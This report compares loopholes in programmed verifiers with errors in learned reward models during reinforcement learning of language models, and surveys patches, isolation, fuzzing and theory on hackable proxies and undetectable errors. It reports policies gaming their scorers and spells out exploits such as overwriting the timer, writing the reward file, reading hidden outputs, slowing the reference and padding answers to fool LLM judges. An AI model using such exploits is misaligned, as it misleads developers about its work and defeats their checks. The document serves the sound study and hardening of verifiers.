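# Are loopholes in programmed verifiers a different kind of problem from errors in learned reward models?

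## Two ways of scoring a model's work, and what a difference in kind would mean

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then usually train them further by reinforcement learning. The model generates answers to a question, a scorer rates each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rated behavior more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. The scorer may be an ordinary computer program, such as one that runs the policy's code against a set of tests, or a second neural network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

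Policies learn to exploit both loopholes in programmed verifiers and errors in learned reward models. They find answers that score well without doing what the developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. On one view, a loophole in a program is an ordinary bug that developers can find and fix, whereas a neural network's errors are diffuse and no list of fixes would cover them all. The opposing view holds that in both cases the score differs from what the developers wanted, and that fixing these differences one at a time will never remove them all from either scorer. Comparing these views requires knowing how each scorer works and what would count as a difference in kind.

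### How training uses the score

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a typical training loop in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of a model trained to reason. For each question the policy writes 16 answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. The procedure then compares each reward with those of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

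Training raises the probability of answers with a positive $A_i$ and lowers the probability of those with a negative $A_i$. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the other 12 receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer has an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each of the others has about −0.58. If all 16 receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that question.

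Training credits the answer as a whole, so every step of a successful attempt becomes more likely, including the wrong turns, as Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. The formula has no term for whether the answer is right, only for whether the scorer passed it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that this kind of training amplifies whatever the scorer accepts.

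### A program as the scorer

A verifier is a program that scores an answer by fixed rules. In mathematics, it is usually an answer checker that extracts the final answer (often from a box that the policy has to use), converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer.

Checking code takes more setup. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers build tasks from public software projects. They take a copy of a project from just before someone fixed a bug, and collect tests that fail on this copy but pass on the repaired one. The policy receives the old copy and a description of the bug, but not the tests. After the policy edits the files, the verifier runs the tests on the edited project and returns a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

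Such a scorer costs little to run and always gives the same answer the same reward. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, partly because rule-based validation is, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". The training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise says that a test-running program "can't be flattered the way a learned scorer can", but adds that no such program exists for most open-ended helpfulness.

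Verifiers also reject correct answers. A checker that compares text character by character will reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Fixing a loophole with a stricter rule can easily cause more of these wrong rejections.

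### A neural network as the scorer

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and an answer and returns one number. Its training data are preference pairs: two answers to the same question $x$, one of which, $y_w$, a person chose over the other, $y_l$. The standard recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It takes the probability that people prefer the chosen answer to be $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the loss

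$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If the network gives both answers the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen answer 2 points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the chosen answer 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 3 means that an answer is better than one to the same question that scored 2, not that it is correct. A larger problem is that the pairs cover a small part of what a policy could write. For an answer unlike any in the data, the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to this gap in coverage. The usual safeguard is a penalty that grows as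 the policy drifts from its starting point, to keep its output closer to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

DeepSeek prepared the data for its helpfulness reward model carefully, to guard against biases it already knew about. It used 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by one of its earlier language models instead of human annotators. That model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order in case it favored whichever came first, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length so that the reward model would not learn to reward length.

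An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to score answers, sometimes against a reference or a list of criteria. It doesn't need preference pairs, but its verdict comes from billions of learned parameters, so it is a learned scorer, like a reward model. Some papers also call learned scorers verifiers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares "rule- and model-based verifiers", and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls two LLM judges "training verifiers". From here on, this report uses "verifier" only for programs.

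### What counts as an exploit

The true objective is what the developers want. Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which only approximates that objective. In the software task above, the true objective is a correct repair and the proxy reward is a pass on the hidden tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the two as $r^*(x,y)$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$, and treat every form of reward hacking as a way of exploiting the difference between them.

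*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term "accepted error" for a wrong answer that the scorer passes. Its example is code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs that the tests omit. With rewards of 0 and 1, the average reward is the share of correct answers plus the share of accepted errors, and training pushes up this sum. If a policy goes from 50% correct answers and 10% accepted errors to 45% and 30%, its average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.75 even though fewer of its answers are correct.

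An exploit is an answer or action that the policy has learned to produce and that earns a high proxy reward without meeting the true objective. Wrong answers that a scorer passes at random can't become exploits, because they give the policy no pattern to learn. Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable when it depends on some feature of the answer and the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. In coding tasks, known exploits include deleting the tests, exiting early with a signal that reports success, and overwriting the timer that measures a program's speed.

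Intent matters to the definition, as a case from *Maco-RL* (2026) shows. On a task from the web framework Django, the policy searched the project's version history, found the fix that human programmers had later published, and used it. Nothing in the result would have made the tests fail. But the policy's developers wanted it to repair bugs, and looking up the repair is a different skill. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly judges cheating in AI evaluations by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, even where no explicit rule forbids it.

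A patch is a change to a scorer or its surroundings that is meant to block an exploit. (Here the word does not refer to the code that a policy submits.) *Maco-RL* removed the version history that exposed fixes, deleted stray copies of the target code, and restored the protected test files so that the policy's edits to them could not affect the score. Learned scorers get patches too. In *Gaia2* (2026), a policy learned to fill its output with strings of increasingly complex code, which led an LLM judge to pass wrong answers. *Gaia2* added a style check, and the exploit stopped.

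The characteristic weakness of neural networks is adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network scores very wrongly and that are often meaningless to people. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one learned grader approved a single blank space as the answer to 66.8% of the problems in a mathematics dataset. Karpathy recalls a judge that gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Bukharin and colleagues found that reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

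### Four tests of a difference in kind

Programs and neural networks plainly differ, but the question is whether they differ in a way that matters to someone trying to stop exploits. Wang and colleagues deny that reward hacking in large models is "a mere collection of localized implementation bugs" and call ad-hoc patches insufficient. They are rejecting several claims at once, and separating these claims gives four working criteria.

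Programmed verifiers and learned reward models may differ in whether anyone can locate the cause of an exploit. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, deliberately built faulty verifiers, including a math checker that accepts the first number anywhere in an answer. A programmer can point to the rule in the code that causes the exploit, whereas a network that approves a blank space has no such rule to read. But some verifier loopholes can't be found in any line of code either, because the cause is a test that nobody wrote.

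The next criterion is whether developers can fix an error without changing other verdicts. Ray ran 100 answers, 60 of them wrong, through two existing math checkers. The looser one accepted 10 of the wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, while neither rejected any of the 40 correct ones. But the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, against 90 for the looser one, and Ray warns that a low error rate can simply reflect a narrower range of accepted formats. Bukharin and colleagues repair their reward model by adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the data and training a new network from scratch, which could change any of its scores.

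One criterion is whether developers can show that a repair closes the whole class of exploits, and it is the criterion most easily confused with success on known cases. Some of Ray's faulty code verifiers accept a program that merely prints the expected result. A verifier that checks only the value a function returns is immune to that trick whatever the program prints, and developers can confirm this by reading the verifier. Few repairs are this easy to prove complete. Ray notes that a measured error rate of zero applies to the cases tried, not to all possible answers. Without a proof, the best available evidence comes from held-out attacks, which the developers did not use while making the patch.

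The last question is whether the supply of exploits runs out. The natural measure is the number of new exploits found in each round of patching. If the supply runs out, that number falls to zero and stays there, even for stronger policies. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a learned grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. The same standard applies to verifiers. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, a model can pass the tests and still seek shortcuts after developers have reduced the known leaks.

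A verifier can meet some of the four criteria and not others. For example, if a test suite omits negative numbers, the cause is easy to find, and a test for them can be added without failing any correct program. The verifier therefore does well on location and clean repair. But a function may have infinitely many possible inputs, and a finite suite covers few of them, so the verifier might still do badly on the other two criteria. The case for a difference in kind is strongest if verifiers meet all four criteria and learned scorers meet none. If only some verifiers meet them, the important boundary is not the one between programs and networks.

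In practice, the question is how long developers can train against each kind of scorer before overoptimization sets in, meaning that the true objective falls while the proxy reward still rises. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which learned from rule-based rewards alone, for 10,400 steps. For R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that more steps against them could lead to reward hacking. Karpathy's rule of thumb is that training against an LLM judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but will not work for 100 or 1,000. That looks too pessimistic as a general limit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy trained against a weak judge peaked at step 200, and one trained against a stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

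DeepSeek's figures also do not measure how much more training can be done against a verifier, because they reflect a company's choices on different tasks. If verifier loopholes run out, developers who patch them can keep training for as long as they have useful problems to set. Otherwise, training against a verifier also needs a stopping point, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps do not indicate where it is.

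## The view that verifier loopholes are ordinary bugs that can be fixed

On this view, developers can fix a loophole in a verifier as they would any other software bug. The argument has four premises. First, people wrote the verifier's rules, so when it passes a wrong answer, someone can trace the error to a particular rule or to something in the verifier's surroundings that the policy was able to change. Second, developers can fix the source of the error without changing anything else. Third, they can test the fix by running the old exploit again. Fourth, a single design change can sometimes block every exploit of a kind, including those nobody has tried yet. The view requires loopholes to stay closed once fixed, so that fixes accumulate, but it does not require verifiers to be sound from the start.

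### A timer that a submission can overwrite

KernelBench is a set of tasks in which a model writes GPU kernels, small programs that do heavy arithmetic on graphics processors. A kernel must give the same output as a reference implementation and should run faster. The reward depends on the speedup, which is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's. The KernelBench harness (the program that runs and scores submissions) measures time with Python's clock function, `time.perf_counter`.

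This function is an ordinary Python attribute, which other code can replace, as Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. A submission needs only one line:

```
time.perf_counter = lambda: 0
```

Every clock reading is now zero, so the kernel appears to take no time, and the harness reports an infinite speedup even though nobody has optimized the kernel. The error is hard to miss and has a definite cause: the harness relies on a clock that the submission can change.

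Zhong and colleagues suggest either checking that the clock is still the original one or moving the timing into a separate process that the submission cannot modify. Other benchmarks use both methods. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another GPU kernel benchmark, reports that AI systems overwrote timing functions in practice. Its harness now checks the memory addresses of the critical timing functions to detect replacements, and also isolates submissions in a subprocess. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the kernel inside a framework that serves a language model, while a client in another process measures the time from sending a request to receiving the response. The kernel cannot change that clock by replacing functions in its own process. Moving its computation to a side channel that the timer doesn't measure wouldn't help either, because the client waits for the final response.

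An external clock is a broader patch than an address check. An address check protects only the functions on its list, so a submission may still falsify the time in another way. An external clock defeats every exploit that changes the clock from inside the submission's process, and a developer can see why without listing those exploits.

The remaining step is a regression test, which checks that an old bug hasn't returned. Here the test can be a slow kernel that contains the line above. The patched harness must give this kernel no credit, and the developers rerun the test whenever they change the harness. Zhong and colleagues did this on a larger scale. They stored 133 attacks based on 15 publicly reported strategies, 49 attacks that a model devised without hints, and 49 honest attempts, then scored the same files with successive versions of the harness.

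The honest attempts exposed a problem with one of the patches. It disabled a Python module that attackers used to inspect the harness, but PyTorch's standard method for loading custom GPU code needs the same module. The share of honest attempts that the harness accepted fell from 98% to zero. The check made during patching missed the problem because the reference solution never used that method. A narrower patch later restored the share to 98%. The first patch therefore affected more than it appeared to, but its side effect had a cause that could be identified and removed.

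All 100 tasks in the first level of KernelBench share one harness, so a timer patch written for one task protects the rest. Fixing such bugs therefore takes much less work than patching each task separately. The shared harness doesn't help with errors in a test written for a single task.

### Designs that close a whole class of exploits

Some checks work without any knowledge of the exploit. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's creators, recommends comparing each result with the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes $2 \times 4096^3$ arithmetic operations, or about 137 billion. An Nvidia H100 processor can perform at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format of the lab's example, so the task takes at least

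$$\frac{137 \times 10^{9}}{990 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.138 \text{ milliseconds}$$

If the harness records an implausibly short time, something is wrong, whether the submission overwrote the timer or skipped the work. Checking for such times will not catch an exploit that produces a believable speed.

The most widely useful design is to grade the work in an environment the policy has never had access to. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this design for an open-weight model trained on nearly a million tasks. In software tasks, Reflection took only the code changes that the policy submitted and tested them in a separate environment, so nothing else the policy had done to its own machine carried over. The company also removed any project history later than the task's starting point, which would have exposed the human programmers' fix, as it did in the Django case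 in *Maco-RL*. For command-line tasks, Reflection at first ran the verifier in the same environment as the policy, but found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and separated the two.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, goes further and treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. Its verifiers run in a separate container, an isolated software environment, and rebuild the program from its source. They run the program as an unprivileged user, an account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs. They also stop the agent's remaining processes before computing the reward. The developers themselves attacked early versions of the verifiers, and the successful attacks show what each measure is for.

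| Task | Exploit | Result before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process writes a reward of 1 into the reward file | Step passed | The score passes through a channel that the agent cannot write to |
| Go toolchain | A program reads the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | The agent's code runs unprivileged, and only the administrator account can read the outputs |
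| Arquillian, a Java project | A planted test runner reports every test as passing | Step passed | The scorer's own test runner loads first |
| BoringSSL, a cryptography library | A cache returns stored outputs for repeated inputs | 194× speedup, against 38× for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

The file permissions close a class of exploits because the operating system applies them to every program that runs under the unprivileged account. The developers don't have to anticipate each program that might try to read the answers. For speed tests, the verifier generates its inputs at grading time and uses different inputs to check correctness and speed, so outputs stored during the correctness check are useless. Other fixes in *Multi-step SWE* are narrower. In another of the developers' own attacks, a submission passed a step by unpacking a hidden copy of the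 official compiler that the task asks the agent to write. The verifier now searches for the original code in every file that the agent can write to, even inside compressed files. This scan blocks the hiding places that the developers thought of, but an agent might still disguise the code in a form that the scan doesn't recognize.

For one family of exploits, isolating the verifier reduced successful attacks far more than repairing loopholes individually. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. To isolate each verifier, the researchers moved it into a fresh environment that receives only a specified set of output files. They then gave the model Claude Opus 5 eight published exploit strategies, such as replacing the Python interpreter with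 a program that writes a passing reward. Its attack success rate was 95.4% on the original tasks and 18.3% after isolation. With up to 15 rounds of automated repair and no isolation, the rate was 82.0%.

KernelBench's verifier has to run a kernel to time it, so Zeng and colleagues also moved the timing out of the submission's process. On 53 tasks, the attack success rate of Opus 5 without hints fell from 93.1% to 3.1%, and that of GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 85.5% to zero. These results are the best evidence for the view that good design can replace a long list of patches, although they come from attackers that could not read the verifier's code.

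### Looking for bugs before training starts

If loopholes are software bugs, developers can look for them with the usual tools before a policy learns them. One such tool is fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, many of them malformed, to see where it fails. Ray applied it to verifiers for three kinds of task: arithmetic, short Python functions, and tool calls, the structured requests a model uses to operate other software. The fuzzer takes a task with a known answer and alters the answer in specific ways. The altered answer might give two contradictory results, omit the final-answer marker, or contain code that handles only the visible tests. The fuzzer then runs each altered answer through a deliberately faulty verifier and a strict one. If only the faulty verifier accepts it, the disagreement points to a missing check.

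Over ten random samples, the faulty verifiers accepted an average of 83% of the wrong answers in arithmetic, 87% in tool calls and 56% in code, while the strict ones accepted none. Ray then added the checks one at a time to see which mattered. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 83% to 23%. A check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical comparison brought the share to zero. In code, refusing to count printed text as a result roughly halved the rate, and hidden tests brought it to zero. For tool calls, the rate reached zero only after five fixes.

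Ray also tested how easily a simple search finds these bugs using only the reward. It found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. Ray then trained a small reinforcement learning program to choose among fixed answer templates. When trained on the faulty arithmetic verifier, the program ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict verifier accepted only 17% of its answers. When trained on the strict verifier instead, it reached a reward of 0.91 from that verifier.

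These results show that fuzzing can find known kinds of bugs on an ordinary computer, without training a language model. They provide little evidence about unknown kinds. Ray planted the bugs and designed the altered answers around them, so the strict verifiers' success was to be expected.

A case from real training at Reflection AI fits this view. The company started from math-verify, a widely used open-source answer checker, and noticed that it accepted some wrong answers. It traced these errors to the step that converts an answer into a mathematical object, which sometimes produced the wrong type. Reflection fixed this by sending symbolic answers to one conversion routine and numerical answers to another. It also added support for more notations, such as "sqrt(13)", so that the checker rejected fewer correct answers.

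For terminal tasks, Reflection searched for loopholes with a stronger method than fixed templates. It gave an adversarial agent a full list of known reward hacks and told it to earn full reward with an incorrect or insufficient solution. But the company discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. With several million candidate tasks, discarding one may take less work than repairing it. Discarding these tasks protects training, but it isn't evidence that developers could have fixed their verifiers.

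### The same procedure on a neural network

Karpathy's story about the LLM judge that gave full marks to "dhdhdhdh" begins much like the timer story. He told Patel that training was going well when the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score, as if the policy had solved all of mathematics. The symptom was as obvious as an infinite speedup, and anyone who read the answers could see that something was wrong.

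The cause is harder to identify. Karpathy attributes the score to the judge having to generalize to text unlike any it had seen in training. This explains why a strange string might receive a strange score, but not why this one received full marks, and it doesn't identify anything in the network that a developer could correct. A developer could add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but the retrained network would have adversarial examples of its own, and Karpathy says there is "an infinity" of them.

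Developers can run a regression test here too, by checking that the new judge rejects the old string. But they have no equivalent of the separate process or the file permission, which would let them conclude that a whole class of bad answers will now fail. Wrapping the judge in ordinary code sometimes helps. The style check in *Gaia2* stopped one exploit without anyone retraining the judge, but such a filter catches only what its author anticipated.

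The word "infinity" supports Karpathy's argument less than it seems to. A math verifier that checks only the first number in an answer also accepts infinitely many wrong answers, since any text can follow that number, but these errors share one cause, so one edit fixes them all. Karpathy's argument therefore needs the stronger claim that a network's errors have no small set of shared causes. He supported this claim with experience rather than measurements. He also conceded that adversarial examples would probably become "harder and harder to find" after a few rounds of retraining, though he was not certain even of that, given the size of these networks. If he is right about the trend, adversarial training could make a learned scorer good enough for a long training run without removing all its errors.

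DeepSeek had acted on similar reasoning in January 2025. Its R1 report said that the company used no neural reward model for R1-Zero because such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes additional resources and complicates the whole training process. Patching a verifier takes an edit and a test run, so ease of repair favored rules wherever they were adequate.

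DeepSeek has used learned scorers in its later reasoning work. A mathematical proof has no final answer that a simple program can compare with a reference. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a language model to grade proofs and used the grades to reward the model that wrote them. As the writer improved, DeepSeek trained the grader further on proofs that had become hard to judge, which is the kind of extra training it had avoided with R1-Zero. Its V3.2 model, from December 2025, was trained with rules for reasoning and agent tasks and a learned scorer for general ones. These choices suggest that DeepSeek had avoided neural reward models because of the resources and risk involved, and was willing to use them when rules could not score the task.

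### Readable rules in an environment nobody fully understands

One objection is that a verifier's code can be readable and still behave in ways nobody foresaw, because it runs on top of an operating system, a programming language and a graphics processor. KernelBench is again an example. According to *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write GPU kernels, the harness ran the reference implementation just before the submission, and the submission's output could end up in memory that still held the reference's correct result. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists a more extreme version among the exploits it has seen, a kernel that does nothing. On its face, the harness runs one program, runs the other and compares their outputs, which gives a reader no reason to suspect leftover data in memory.

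Another exploit works even with an accurate clock. The speedup is a ratio, so a submission can raise it by slowing down the reference. Zhong and colleagues report that one of their attacking agents used Python's memory-management tools to find the reference model in memory, then made it perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The harness recorded a 93,862-fold speedup. A developer who had just secured the timer could easily have thought the speed measurement was safe.

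Both exploits still have the properties that the view relies on. Once someone notices them, the cause can be explained in a sentence, and a small design change, such as running the reference and the submission in separate processes, prevents them. Readable code helps people who search for bugs. In 49 attempts without access to the harness code, the stronger model that Zhong and colleagues used for testing never found the trick of slowing down the reference, while weaker agents that could read the code used it twice. The objection therefore barely weakens the claim that verifier bugs can be diagnosed and repaired, but it refutes the stronger claim that careful reading will reveal them all in advance.

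Isolation stops a submission from changing the verifier, but the verifier still has to check the submission's output, and its rules for doing so may be wrong. After Zeng and colleagues isolated the KernelBench verifiers and moved the timing out of process, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded in 92.5% of attempts when it could read the verifier's code. A policy in training usually cannot read that code, and attackers without access to it had low success rates. But those rates probably understate what a policy could find over a large training run. The researchers allowed only three attempts per task in each condition, whereas Reflection's training run produced more than 100 million attempts across its tasks, with each success making similar behavior more likely.

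People who maintain these systems describe the work as unfinished. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits, "often even harder to detect", appear after it patches the known ones, and it recommends inspecting any high-scoring output by hand. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, calls the cheat-proofing of GPU kernel competitions an unsolved issue. In addition to separation, Reflection AI used an LLM judge to examine the software and terminal solutions that passed their verifiers. Any solution the judge flagged as reward hacking lost its credit for correctness. Reflection AI had to update the judge's instructions during the run because the policy kept producing new hacks.

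## The view that both are one failure and patching cannot end it

On the opposing view, Reflection AI's repeated updates are to be expected. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they train against a proxy. If some answers score well without meeting the true objective, training will tend to find them, and once developers block those, it will find others. This argument applies whether the score comes from a program or a neural network.

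The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's language models, takes this position in *The Verification Horizon*. It calls reward hacking "not a bug that can be patched" and regards it as the inevitable result of sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective. The team argues that the objective stays imperfect because people who ask for software often can't state all their expectations until they see a program that violates one, so nobody can write tests for those expectations in advance. The team reports that monitoring sharply reduced exploitation in its own training. It recommends improving the scorer for as long as the policy improves, but claims that this work is never finished.

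Wang and colleagues argue more generally that the problem lies in compression, whatever the source of the reward. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a scorer compresses all of them into one number. A program that checks only the final result can fail to distinguish a valid proof from an invented one. A reward model loses information elsewhere, by reducing many people's varied judgments to a single scale. But compression alone does no harm. A scorer that gave 1 to every correct proof and 0 to every incorrect one would also discard most of the information in a proof, and it would have no exploits. The argument also depends on the claim that real scorers give some bad answers at least as much reward as good ones.

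### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this concern into a definition and a theorem. Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true objective, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

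Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. A single such pair is enough.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the two rooms by 2 points to 1. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no two choices of rooms produce such a reversal, so an incomplete proxy can be safe.

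A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic stops being safe if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days, while another cleans only the attic, on 60% of days. The first earns 0.5 from the proxy and is worth 1.5 to the owner. The second earns more from the proxy, 0.6, but is worth only 0.6 to the owner.

The theorem generalizes this example. If the true objective distinguishes between policies and the set of possible policies contains an open set, then an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same reward or rank all policies exactly as the true objective does. A set is open if the probabilities of any policy in it can all shift slightly, in any combination, without taking the policy out of the set. One example is the set of all policies that give every action some chance. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly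 deterministic policies does not avoid the result, because those sets also contain open sets.

The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function has one fixed direction in which average reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true objective differ, some small step raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In an open set of policies, a small enough step of this kind stays within the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from a broader result that also covers agents trained in a faulty simulation of their environment.

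For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that every true objective has some proxy that is informative, ranks the policies differently from the objective, and is not hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition. The policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line, because along a line two reward functions can only agree everywhere or conflict everywhere. Even the corrected result establishes only that such a proxy exists, so developers can't use it to check whether their own proxy is safe.

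Neither theorem fits a language model well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or pieces of words, choosing a third token after every possible pair involves $10^{15}$ probabilities, a thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. The network can't vary all these probabilities independently, so the policies it can represent contain no open set. Because computers store parameters with limited precision, those policies are also finite in number, which is the case the weaker theorem covers. For a particular model and scorer, measurements are more informative than either theorem. If a later version of a policy earns more reward than an earlier one but gives fewer correct answers, the proxy is hackable.

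Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is also very strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts reversals of any size, including those between policies that training would never produce. For example, a dishwashing reward would rank a robot that learned to solve climate change below one that washes dishes well, even though the first would do more good, but no one expects a robot to learn to solve climate change by practising dishwashing.

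Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition of hackability for proxies that correlate with the true objective under some starting policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true objective than the starting policy. Suppose a model starts with 45% correct answers and, after perfect optimization, ends with 70% correct answers and 30% accepted errors. Its scorer has many exploits but is not hackable by this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method produces repaired reward functions that are not hackable by this standard. Whether patching can end therefore depends on the goal, since it may be possible to ensure that training does more good than harm even if it is impossible to remove every reversal.

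### How reward rises while correctness falls

Skalse and colleagues ask whether a harmful move exists. To study when training makes such a move, Moya and colleagues consider a fixed scorer that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is then $p$, and the share of all answers that are correct is $p(1-q)$.

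Suppose $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The reward goes up by 0.2. Correctness falls from $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ to $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$, and accepted errors grow from 5% of all answers to 35%.

With a dot for the rate of change, correctness gains $(1-q)\dot p$ from rising acceptance and loses $p\dot q$ from the growing share of errors. It falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

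The remaining question is what makes $q$ grow. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which a small change to the policy's parameters most increases the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. In an idealized version of training with exact, continuous updates, $q$ grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

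The second term is never negative, and it increases with $q$. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so a large share tends to sustain itself. The first term measures whether moving the policy from rejected answers toward correct ones also moves it from correct answers toward accepted errors. For example, if correct answers were usually shorter than rejected ones, and accepted errors shorter still, training would favor short answers, and therefore accepted errors most of all.

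This side effect allows a rare exploit to spread. In the simplest case that Moya and colleagues work out, there is one answer of each kind, each with its own parameter, and $q$ grows only if the accepted error is already more likely than the correct answer. In the example above, where they start at 5% and 45%, $q$ would shrink. A neural network uses the same parameters for many answers, so what it learns from correct answers can also make a rare exploit more common.

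In their small simulations, the outcome depended on what share of accepted answers were wrong at the start. When half were wrong, correctness fell throughout. With 30% wrong, it rose and then fell. With 10% wrong, correctness and reward were both still rising when the simulation ended. The scorer had exploits in all three cases. A patch that blocks only the most common exploits might therefore move a training run from the first case to the third, even if many rare ones remain.

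The type of error may matter as well as the number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) starts from an exact reward for each step of a task and degrades it in meaningful ways rather than at random, which makes it possible to trace the resulting damage to a particular property of the scorer. If some errors do much more damage than others, knowing that all scorers are imperfect doesn't help much in predicting how reliable any one of them will be.

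### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor is guaranteed to detect the problem from the training record alone, even if the record contains every question, answer, verdict and parameter update.

The proof compares two hypothetical worlds with the same scorer, initial policy and random choices. Every answer the scorer accepts is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the scorer's verdicts, never the true labels, so the policy writes the same answers and receives the same updates in both worlds. A monitor that reads these identical records must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, so it is wrong in one of them, and collecting more verdicts from the same scorer doesn't help.

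Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For this case, the proof takes a world with both correct and incorrect accepted answers and creates a second world by swapping their labels. Whatever a monitor concludes about a given answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its chance of error is 50% or more in at least one of them. Automatic corrections fail under the same swap, because an adjustment that reduces accepted errors in one world reduces correct answers in the other.

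The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy has this limitation too. It restricts how much the rate of accepted errors can change, but doesn't determine whether the rate goes up or down. If the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of drift, is 0.02, the rate can have changed by at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$, or ten percentage points.

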